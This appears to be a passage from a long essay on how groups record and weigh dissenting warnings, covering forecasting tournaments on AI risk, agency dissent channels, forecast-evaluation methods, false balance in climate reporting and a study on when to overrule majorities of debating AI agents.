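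The organizers found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. They also found few events before 2030 that would settle the argument, because the groups mostly expected similar things in the near future. The groups differed more about the longer term and about how much evidence a claim of catastrophe needs. Skeptics tended to expect slower change and thought people would respond to problems as they arose. When the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

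These results count against the simplest version of the claim that discussion suppresses outliers. But the participants didn't have to agree on anything, and the organizers had chosen or grouped them in ways that gave people on each side plenty of allies. Asch found that even one ally makes it much easier to resist a majority. Dissent is harder for a lone expert on a committee that has to sign a joint report.

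The institute's follow-up paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), checked some of the shorter-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This slightly favors the experts, but people who did well on near-term questions didn't have consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so nobody can yet use these scores to decide which side is right about extinction.

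The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes in words how experts disagree about the danger that people could lose control of AI systems. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be.

Saying that experts disagree is fairer than leaving out either side, and it would be hard to agree on a probability in a report backed by some 30 governments. But the statement would be equally true whether the panel split nine to one or evenly, and whether the alarmed experts meant a 2% or a 50% chance. If an appendix listed the authors' individual estimates, officials could see how many experts were alarmed and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

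### Official dissent channels

Some agencies give employees a formal way to disagree, mainly to get their objections onto the record and in front of someone with authority.

NASA strengthened its procedures after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003. Engineers had worried that a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, and managers had turned down their requests for pictures. Vaughan saw a decision-making process similar to the one before Challenger. Under NASA's current rules, an employee who disagrees with a decision can ask the next level of management to review it. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their competing positions, and their reasons. The dispute can go up to the head of the agency. Engineering and safety staff also have a chain of command separate from the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule.

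In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could again break off its fuel tank. Unlike the officials responsible for Challenger, the agency's head, Michael Griffin, knew who disagreed and why when he decided to launch. The two dissenters put their objections in writing but didn't try to block the flight, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

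The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two procedures for employee dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to approve it and attach a written explanation, which the managers who sign the document must address. To challenge an established position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion." A small panel, including someone from a list the employee suggests, reviews the opinion. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

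In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the second procedure to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his view the following year. The rejection doesn't mean the procedure failed, because experts had examined his argument and answered it in writing. Thiokol's engineers didn't get that kind of review.

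The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to tell the department's leaders that they disagree with a policy, and the policy planning staff coordinates a reply, normally within two months. The rules forbid retaliation. In July 2021, 23 staff members at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and urged a faster evacuation. The secretary of state read the message and replied, and some evacuation flights began that month. Kabul fell on August 15, earlier than the staff had warned.

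It is hard to know how often such channels change decisions, because the famous messages are mostly ones that officials rejected and someone later leaked. A message that quietly persuaded an official would attract much less attention. The channels also can't help people who don't use them. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of Aman reservists took their complaints about stifled dissent to an outside auditor, although Aman had long given its analysts an official way to disagree.

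### The false alarms nobody remembers

Lists of ignored warnings exaggerate how often dissenters are right, because people look for a warning after a disaster. If an agency receives 200 objections and four of them precede disasters, a book about those four disasters will make it look as if the dissenters were always right, when they were right 2% of the time.

Most retellings of the Challenger accident include only the warning about the O-rings, because the other hazards officials were warned about didn't cause it. After the conference call, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site gave NASA managers three reasons to cancel the launch: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. The company that built the shuttle itself was also worried about the ice. Officials had to consider all three hazards before the launch without knowing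 which one mattered. The ice warning may still have been sound, because a real danger doesn't cause an accident every time.

A false alarm also helps explain Israel's mistake in 1973. That spring, Israel's leaders feared an Egyptian attack and kept the army on heightened alert for months at considerable expense. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, correctly said that war was unlikely. This made it easier to believe him when he wrongly repeated that assessment in October.

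Officials can also act on a warning and regret it. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at a US Army base, scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated over 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and the program stopped after reports linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. Preparing vaccines may have been a sensible precaution, but vaccinating the public before the virus had spread did more harm than the planners expected.

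Successful warnings are also missing from the lists, because nobody writes a report on a collapse that was prevented. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier realized that a strong storm might topple the Citicorp tower he had helped design in New York. Workers secretly welded its joints at night, and most of the public didn't learn of the danger until 1995.

A fairer test would start with a complete file of dissents instead of a list of disasters. Researchers could take every differing professional opinion that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff have filed, including those that managers accepted, and ask outside engineers to judge each one using only what people knew at the time. They could then check what happened and how much each recommended precaution would have cost. For the rarest dangers, even a complete file may contain no disasters, so the reviewers would have to judge the dissents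 mostly by their reasoning.

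## How can a group tell a prescient minority from a crank?

A tool that records dissent will preserve baseless warnings along with sound ones. Most of these warnings probably don't deserve attention, and someone still has to decide which ones do.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 dissenting warnings and five are sound, meaning here that a disaster will happen unless someone acts. If the agency's screen passes 80% of the sound warnings and 5% of the rest, it lets through four sound warnings and about 50 unsound ones. Only about 7% of the warnings that pass are sound.

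That looks like a poor result, but it may be good enough. If a disaster costs 100, the value of the screen depends on what each precaution costs:

| Policy | Cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution costs 1, act on all 1,000 warnings | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Precaution costs 1, act on the 54 that pass | 54 | 400 | +346 |
| Precaution costs 20, act on the 54 that pass | 1,080 | 400 | −680 |
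| Precaution costs 20, review the 54 at a cost of 1 each, act on the 4 sound ones | 134 | 400 | +266 |

If a precaution is cheap, the agency can act on every warning that passes screening, provided that screening costs less than about 0.35 per warning. If the precaution is expensive, the agency needs reviewers to look more closely. It is worth paying them up to about 6 per warning if they always recognize a sound one, or 3 if they miss half of the sound warnings but never pass a baseless one.

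This screen passes 80% of sound warnings and 5% of baseless ones, a ratio of 16. That ratio determines how much a pass should change anyone's mind. Here, a pass raises the odds that a warning is sound from 1:199 to about 1:12. A sign that appears in 80% of sound warnings and 60% of baseless ones has a ratio of only 1.3, so it barely helps. The screen's rates are invented, and it isn't obvious that any real sign does as well.

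### Track records

The most natural check is whether the dissenter has been right before. On the ten-member panel, this works badly for the catastrophe itself, because ten years without one lower the odds that the lone expert is right by only 20%.

A record of many forecasts is much more informative. Suppose the lone expert has also given a 20% chance to each of twenty other, unrelated dangers that her colleagues put at 0.1%, and none of them happened. The chance of that is about 1% if her estimates were right and 98% if her colleagues' were, so the record cuts the odds in her favor about 85-fold. If she began with an equal 10% share of the panel's weight, just four dangers that didn't happen would be enough to take her below the 4.5% needed for her estimate to justify the precaution.

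A disaster is 200 times as likely on her estimate as on theirs, so even one among the twenty, with nineteen quiet outcomes, would nearly triple the odds in favor of her estimate. Someone who gives rare dangers a 20% chance should look wrong most of the time, and a panel that counts only how often her fears came true will underrate her.

The twenty forecasts have to be comparable to the one in dispute, though. A good record of forecasting next year's inflation gives a panel little evidence that someone can forecast a once-in-a-century flood. Cooke's performance weights have the same limitation.

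### Judging people only after a disaster

Forecasters usually get public attention after a disaster, which is a bad time to compare them. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed why by simulating 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first makes the best use of the available information, and the second always predicts the long-run average. The third, an "extremist", adds 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions, on a scale where only 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64.

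| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the worst overall record but looks like the best forecaster when judged only after a disaster. Judging forecasters this way also gives them a reason to exaggerate because, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, they aren't penalized for predicting extreme events that never happen. It can also lead to careful people being punished. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

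Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. People who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme events, so those who correctly predict one are disproportionately people who rely on intuition and make many wild forecasts. The researchers found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts by professional economists. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the economists' forecasts, three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. Forecasters who had a big success by defying the consensus were the least accurate over the long run.

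This is consistent with the calculation that being right about one disaster in twenty forecasts should count in the lone expert's favor, because that calculation included her misses. But luck can produce the same record. If 100 cranks each warn of twenty dangers, and each danger has a real probability of 0.1%, about two of the cranks will see one come true.

Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. A panel would collect every case in which the lone expert gave an event a 20% chance and check whether about a fifth of those events occurred. This requires a record that includes forecasts of events that never happened, which is a good reason to archive dissent even when it looks wrong.

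### Answers that are more popular than expected

Track records don't help when a person is new or a question is unlike any before it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that needs only one question. Each person answers it and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is "surprisingly popular," meaning it gets more votes than people predicted on average.

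*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) illustrates the rule with Prelec's data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. Of the people asked, 68% wrongly said yes. Those who said yes mostly expected others to say yes too, and so did many who said no, because they knew the mistake was common. On average, people predicted that 89% would say yes. Fewer did, so "no" was surprisingly popular, and it is correct (the capital is Olympia).

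To see why this can work, imagine one world in which a claim is true and 90% of people believe it, and another in which it is false and 60% believe it. A majority believes the claim in both worlds, so a majority vote alone can't distinguish them. Prelec and colleagues prove that adding people's confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem either. But suppose people also predict how many others believe the claim. They know the two percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. If the claim is false, the actual vote is 60%, which is below the predictions.

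The method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged from photographs, and the prices of artworks. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The art results are the most relevant to warnings. Everyone knows expensive works are rare, so most people guess low when they see an unfamiliar work. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Voting counted the shared knowledge that expensive works are rare once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Nine experts who all start from the fact that catastrophes are rare may likewise be repeating one piece of evidence.

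### Where the method fails

The method can only use what people know. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if people's evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. People must also make their predictions before they learn how others voted, because otherwise they would predict the count they had seen and no answer would be more popular than predicted.

It also works poorly on a small panel. Suppose ten members answer privately whether the risk exceeds 1%, and only the lone expert says yes, so the "yes" vote is 10%. If her nine colleagues each expect 5% to say yes and she expects 10%, the average prediction is 5.5%, below the actual vote, and "yes" wins. But if the nine already know her opinion and expect 10%, and she hopes for one ally and expects 20%, the average is 11%, above the actual vote, and "no" wins. A difference of a few points in the predictions changes the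 result, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

She could also cheat. In the second case, if she claimed to expect no support, the average would fall to 9% and "yes" would win. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes nobody answers strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions to discourage strategic answers.

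A bigger problem for telling a prescient minority from a crank is that the method assumes a claim attracts more believers when it is true, which need not hold for rumors. If 3% of people believe that a comet will strike next year, and everyone guesses that 1% do, the belief is surprisingly popular. This shows that the belief is more common than people expected, but not that the believers have better evidence.

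Predicting future events is also harder than recalling state capitals. Lee and colleagues originally reported that the method slightly outperformed the majority on 256 American football games. In *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, they disclosed that a coding error had affected those results. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, describe it as having done worse than the majority in that study, and ran three new ones. Except in the basketball study, whose participants were already knowledgeable, they also looked separately at people who had scored well on a quiz about the subject:

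| What people predicted | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games, high scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections, high scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The largest of these gains amounts to three or four elections, and the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight did better in all three studies. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than the majority, at 71.8% against 77.3%. That group had only 32 members, but the result suggests that dissenters should not be the judges of their own expertise. None of these studies involved rare events, so they give a panel on catastrophes little reason to base its decisions on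 the method alone.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Another approach is to study the people who give warnings and those who dismiss them. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy examined experts whom officials had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke writes that these experts and their warnings share attributes that should help distinguish someone likely to be right from a baseless alarmist.

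Clarke and Eddy's checklist for judging warnings is called the Cassandra Coefficient. Clarke told Big Think that it has four headings: the person giving the warning, the decision makers, the issue and the critics. Garber (2017) counts 24 factors in *Warnings*, a review of Clarke and Eddy's book. They include whether the disaster would be the first of its kind, whether responsibility is spread among many officials, and whether the person giving the warning has an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy leave an analyst to judge each factor, and don't turn them into a formula.

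The checklist has the same weakness as any list of ignored warnings. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) notes that the seven historical case studies all concern accurate predictions. Even if all seven experts relied on data and felt personally responsible for raising the alarm, most mistaken alarmists may have done the same. Those traits would then have a ratio close to 1.

Many of the factors also explain why people ignore a warning, which is a separate question from whether it is true. Cranks also predict disasters that nobody has ever seen, and they can be off-putting too.

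Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, tried to use the checklist. One of the book's heroes foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but the reviewer says that thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies, and that their correct and mistaken warnings look too much alike. The checklist gave somewhat low priority to warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which were correct. For other cases, including Al Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (a joke name for water), the reviewer's answer was "maybe" each time. Another analyst might score the same cases differently, which is itself a weakness of the checklist.

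The book's Japanese example also makes the wrong comparison. Several people warned that Japan's tsunami defenses were too weak, and one of them persuaded the owners of a nuclear site to protect it. The only difference the reviewer could find was that this person seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. All of these people were right, so comparing them can help a dissenter learn how to be heard, but it can't help a group tell a prescient dissenter from a crank.

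The checklist is more useful as a list of bad reasons for dismissing someone than as a way to identify who is right. An official about to reject a warning because the event has never happened before, or because dealing with it is somebody else's job, can notice that neither reason is evidence against the warning. Testing whether the checklist can identify who is right would require a complete file of old dissents, including the mistaken ones.

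### Agreeing on an early indicator

The two sides of a dispute can also look for an earlier event on which they expect different things. Suppose the panel plans to run the backup generator at half load for an hour. The lone expert, who expects it to fail under full load, gives a 70% chance that its voltage will drop during this trial. Her colleagues give 10%. If she starts with an equal share of the panel's weight, the trial changes it substantially:

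| Result of the trial | Odds in her favor change by a factor of | Her new weight | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage drops | 7 | 44% | 8.8% |
| Voltage holds | 1/3 | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The two possible results fall on opposite sides of the 1% precaution threshold, so an hour's trial would do more to settle the dispute than several uneventful decades. Both sides have to write down their probabilities beforehand, or the losing side can say afterwards that it had expected the result.

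The arithmetic works only if such an event exists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk found few before 2030. A dissenter who can't name an early indicator isn't necessarily a crank, because some real dangers give no early sign that would distinguish them from a false alarm. An indicator can also mislead if it measures a different problem. A generator might run smoothly in a trial at half load and still fail at full load. If the lone expert expects this, she should say so before the trial and give a probability for its result that is closer to her colleagues'.

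### Learning when to overrule a majority of AI agents

Software can learn which minorities tend to be right when thousands of disputes have known answers. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Minority Sentinel* for debates between three AI agents based on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents answered 1,754 questions separately, then debated each one for two rounds. After the debates, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%.

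The researchers described each debate with 22 measurements, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of these measurements by rating the arguments' quality without seeing the correct answer. A program that combines many small decision trees then estimated the chance that the minority was right, and overturned the majority when that chance was high enough.

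| Method | Right to overturn | Wrong to overturn | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |

The program rescued fewer than a quarter of the correct minorities, but it was right four times out of five when it intervened. GPT-4o rescued more, but its mistakes made the results worse than leaving the vote alone. He and colleagues think that GPT-4o shares the debating agents' blind spots. Removing GPT-4o's ratings from the program reduced the gain by only 0.29 points, so most of the useful information came from how the agents behaved. The most useful measurements were the numbers of endorsements each side received. A majority is less reliable when the minority's reasoning has won nearly as many endorsements as the majority's.

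On arithmetic problems, all 11 interventions were right, probably because a lone agent can point to a specific mistake in a calculation. On commonsense questions, three of the five interventions were right. In six of the nine wrong interventions, the majority had been right and had argued reasonably, but the lone agent behaved just like a correct one. It held its position, offered seemingly independent arguments, or sounded confident, all of which a persistent human crank can also do.

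The scoring also subtracts as much for a wrong intervention as it adds for a right one, which doesn't suit catastrophes. If each lone answer were a warning, with a precaution costing 1 and a disaster costing 100, acting on a correct warning would gain 99 and acting on a false one would lose 1. GPT-4o's choices would then be worth about 6,800, compared with about 3,900 for the program's, and always siding with the minority would be worth the most, at about 16,800. That policy works only because one lone agent in four was right. If only five warnings in 1,000 were sound, acting on all 1,000 would lose money.

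A panel on catastrophes couldn't train such a program, because the program learns from disputes whose answers are known. If only one warning in 200 is sound, collecting 175 sound ones would take 35,000 warnings, all with known outcomes. The researchers also needed known answers to choose the program's confidence cutoff for each set of questions, and the best cutoff ranged from 60% to 94%. They admit that some cutoffs, chosen from few examples, may have worked by luck. With a single cutoff for every subject, the gain was at most 1.08 points. Nobody has tested whether a program trained on school science questions could recognize a sound warning about a dam.

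### How long should a dissent stay open?

Every screen misses some sound warnings, so a group also has to decide when to stop considering a warning it has rejected. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a related problem in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), using a computer model of scientists who share their results. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments, although it learns more slowly.

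*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of any colleagues she is in contact with. A doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one from her own patients.

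That last feature makes early agreement dangerous. If the new drug does badly by chance and every doctor hears about it, they may all go back to the old drug. No further evidence about the new drug arrives, so the mistake becomes permanent. If the doctors instead talk only to their two neighbors in a ring, the bad news reaches a few of them at a time. Others keep using the new drug, and their results can eventually correct the error.

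Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other settings and found that the benefit of slower communication mostly disappears. With ten doctors, it is under two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upward. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, a fully connected group gets the right answer 99.12% of the time and a ring gets it every time, but the connected group takes an average of 20 rounds and the ring takes 1,977. Slower communication helps noticeably only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equal. In other cases, it mainly delays the answer.

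Evidence from real groups is mixed. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to replicate when they came from centralized research communities, whose experiments weren't independent. But *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024), an analysis of experiments in which people exchanged estimates, found that communication usually made individuals more accurate. Neither finding shows how long a group should wait before agreeing.

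The ten-member panel is small and has little data, so it is closer than most groups to the cases where Zollman's effect appears. Still, its members aren't running thousands of trials, and Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities fit which model. They also point out that a group can avoid settling too early without hiding evidence from anyone. Some members can keep investigating the less promising theory, or the group can require more data before it settles. On the panel, everyone would hear the lone expert's argument, and someone would keep testing the generator after the vote went against her.

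A fixed time limit would suit her case badly. If her view starts with a weight of 10% and the only new evidence is that time passes without incident, it takes four decades for the weight to fall below the 4.5% that justifies the precaution. A rule that closed every dissent after five years would close hers with almost no evidence against it. A half-load trial in which the voltage held could justify closing it in an hour.

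## Do tools that preserve dissent favor caution?

Preserving dissent seems likely to make groups more cautious. When most members see a danger, the group will probably respond without a tool that preserves minority views. Such a tool makes a difference mainly when only a few people see the danger, as happened before the Hamas attack of 2023. If these tools preserve more warnings, the groups that use them should take more precautions.

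This argument holds only if the alarmed side is the minority. A neutral tool preserves the views of whoever is outnumbered, including people who think the majority is too worried. In 1976, such a tool would have preserved the objections of an official who opposed mass vaccination against swine flu.

### The mirror panel

Suppose a second panel has the opposite split, with nine experts putting the chance of the catastrophe at 5% and a lone optimist putting it at 0.01%. The precaution still costs 1 and averts a loss of 100, so the threshold is still 1%.

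| Formula | Original panel (nine at 0.1%, one at 20%) | Mirror panel (nine at 5%, one at 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.17% | 2.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1% | 5% |
| Median | 0.1% | 5% |

On the mirror panel, every formula gives a risk above 1%. Under the linear pool, the optimist's recorded estimate can't change the decision unless he gets more than about 80% of the weight, whereas the lone expert on the original panel needed only about 4.5%. Both estimates are recorded in the same way, so the tilt toward caution comes from the decision rule, which sets a low threshold because the precaution is so cheap.

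If the precaution cost 4.8 instead, the optimist's nine colleagues would buy it based on their own estimate of 5%. But the linear pool of all ten estimates is 4.5%, so the panel would turn it down. Preserving the optimist's view would then make the panel less cautious.

The linear pool is also biased toward caution when risks are small. If nine members say 5%, the tenth can raise the average by up to 9.5 percentage points but lower it by only half a point. The logarithmic pool is more balanced. The lone expert multiplies the original panel's odds by about 1.7, and the optimist divides the mirror panel's odds by about 1.9.

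An organizer can also bias the record by asking one-sided questions. An organizer who asks only "Has the group overlooked any danger?" will collect only warnings. It would be fairer to also ask whether the group has exaggerated a danger and whether the precaution could do harm.

### Minorities who opposed caution

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies paid for research that questioned whether smoking causes lung cancer. One company's internal memo read, "Doubt is our product." They found that some of the scientists involved later cast doubt on global warming. In both cases, the scientific minority opposed precautions.

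A company in this position benefits for as long as the question looks open, even if it never wins the argument. A rule that keeps all dissent under consideration indefinitely would therefore suit it well.

An institution that protects a minority view without saying how small the minority is can give a distorted picture of the debate, as news reporting on global warming did. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied 636 news stories about global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to it, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural changes explained everything. Another 35% covered both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closest to climate scientists' view. Only 6% stressed the doubts, so most of the distortion came from reporters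 who were trying to be fair.

False balance means giving two claims similar prominence when the evidence for them is very unequal. In *A dangerous balancing act*, Grimes (2019) warns that it has severe consequences for health and the environment. Printing the numbers on each side would help, and so would the proportional word limits that Boehmer and colleagues proposed for summaries. Surveys found that 97% of the relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change, so under proportional limits the other 3% would get 18 words of a 600-word article, instead of the 300 they would get under an equal split.

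Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's study confused what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The study also counted balanced coverage of whether governments should act immediately as bias. This is a good objection, because someone can accept all of the climate science and still prefer voluntary measures, much as the family with the graves can accept the geology and still oppose the dam. A tool should report how much expert support a factual claim has, but it shouldn't use that figure to play down a minority's values.

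False balance has since become less common, at least on whether humans are causing climate change. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues examined newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% accurately described the human role in climate change and about 6% were falsely balanced. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the second also included editorials and letters.

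In *Climate journalism is broken*, Pielke argues that the campaign against false balance worked too well and drove certain voices out of the press. He cites a finding that one study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, not yet peer-reviewed, received eight times as much coverage as the most-covered peer-reviewed paper of 2020. One example doesn't show that alarming claims generally get too much attention. But an editor who has rightly stopped printing denials of human-caused warming could plausibly also drop a legitimate dispute about how much warming contributed to a particular heatwave.

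### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

If some dissent does more harm than good, a tool could try to filter it out. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, offer a test. They focus on dissent that slows the growth of knowledge, and argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this sense if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
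2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Their discussion of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human estrogen, illustrates the second and third conditions. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen. That choice protected the manufacturers by making a false alarm less likely, but it made the studies more likely to miss a real danger. It also broke a standard of toxicology that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

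Bad research doesn't always hinder good research. Biddle and Leuschner point out that a flawed paper disputing Einstein's account of simultaneity would do little damage, because nobody powerful would gain from spreading it. But in 2005, after critics challenged a well-known graph of past temperatures, a US congressman demanded extensive records from its lead author, the climate scientist Michael Mann, and several other scientists. Mann wrote that replying took a great deal of time and required legal advice. Scientists who expect this treatment may avoid a subject or state their conclusions more timidly.

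The philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that commonly proposed tests for identifying bad dissent are flawed. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, summarizes their objections to this test. Denying that HIV causes AIDS, or claiming that childhood vaccines are unsafe, goes against the interests of drug companies, so such dissent fails the third condition. The second condition is also hard to apply, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. One side may discard data as noise that the other considers a real signal.

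Miller notes that the vaccine and HIV examples don't refute the test, because Biddle and Leuschner never claimed that it catches all harmful dissent. But the test can only catch dissent that protects producers at the public's expense, and that limitation matters for a tool that is supposed to be neutral. If a panel used the test as a filter, the tool would favor caution, because it would remove some baseless reassurance while keeping baseless alarms, such as false warnings about vaccines.

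Miller proposes replacing the test with three conditions, any of which would make dissent inappropriate: it came from an illegitimate political process, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, or its standards of evidence are unworkable. In one experiment, almost all the ladybugs that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In a second, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. The second study would meet Miller's third condition, since its design made it very unlikely to find harm.

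Miller's second condition doesn't favor alarm or reassurance, but it is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. Doctors say that withholding HIV drugs puts patients at risk, while HIV deniers say that the drugs themselves cause AIDS. Miller suggests relying on whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That is sensible advice for a health ministry, but it requires deciding who is probably right before applying the test, so it can't help a panel that is still trying to decide.

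Knowing a dissenter's motives isn't enough to tell whether the dissent is harmful, either. Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that an outside agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful. Suppose the optimist on the mirror panel works for the company that would have to pay for the precaution. That is a good reason to check his calculations, but if they meet the usual standards, his dissent isn't harmful by Biddle and Leuschner's test.

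The remaining dispute is about what to do with suspicious dissent. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, also by de Melo-Martín and Intemann, calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous." Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, replies that people should at least expose manufactured dissent. A tool can do this without deleting anything, by showing who paid for the research, how many experts agree with it, and what experts say in reply. An argument map would also spare scientists like Mann from answering the same objection repeatedly. Labeling dissent seems much safer than filtering it, since a mistaken label is easier to correct than the loss of a warning.

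### When the precaution is dangerous

So far, the precaution has had a known cost and no dangers of its own. Suppose instead that it has a probability $r$ of causing a separate loss of 100. If $p$ is the probability of the original catastrophe, the precaution is worth taking only when

$$100p>1+100r$$

Suppose all ten experts on a panel put $p$ at 2%. Nine put $r$ at 0.1%, so they favor taking the precaution whenever $p$ is above 1.1%. The tenth puts $r$ at 20%. Including her estimate raises the linear pool for $r$ to 2.1% and the threshold to 3.1%, so the panel should reject the precaution. She is warning of catastrophe, as the original lone expert was, but her estimate counts against acting.

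If the panel splits nine to one on both the original danger and the danger of the precaution, and the lone dissenter on each puts the risk at 20%, both pooled risks are 2.1%. The precaution would then cost 1 without reducing the overall risk. A panel that kept only one of the two warnings would reach a confident decision for the wrong reason.

The town could face the same problem if the dam's purpose is to prevent floods. Refusing to build it protects people from the fault but leaves them exposed to the river. The engineer who remembers the old survey and a neighbor who predicts a disastrous flood are both asking the town to be careful. To compare their warnings, the town needs to estimate both the danger of building the dam and the danger of not building it.

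### Keeping a view without giving it control

A group can keep a minority view on record without letting the minority decide. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses proposals for expert committees to publish minority reports and to adopt the US Supreme Court's practice of writing dissenting opinions. A justice who disagrees with a ruling can publicly explain why and may persuade a later court, but the ruling still stands.

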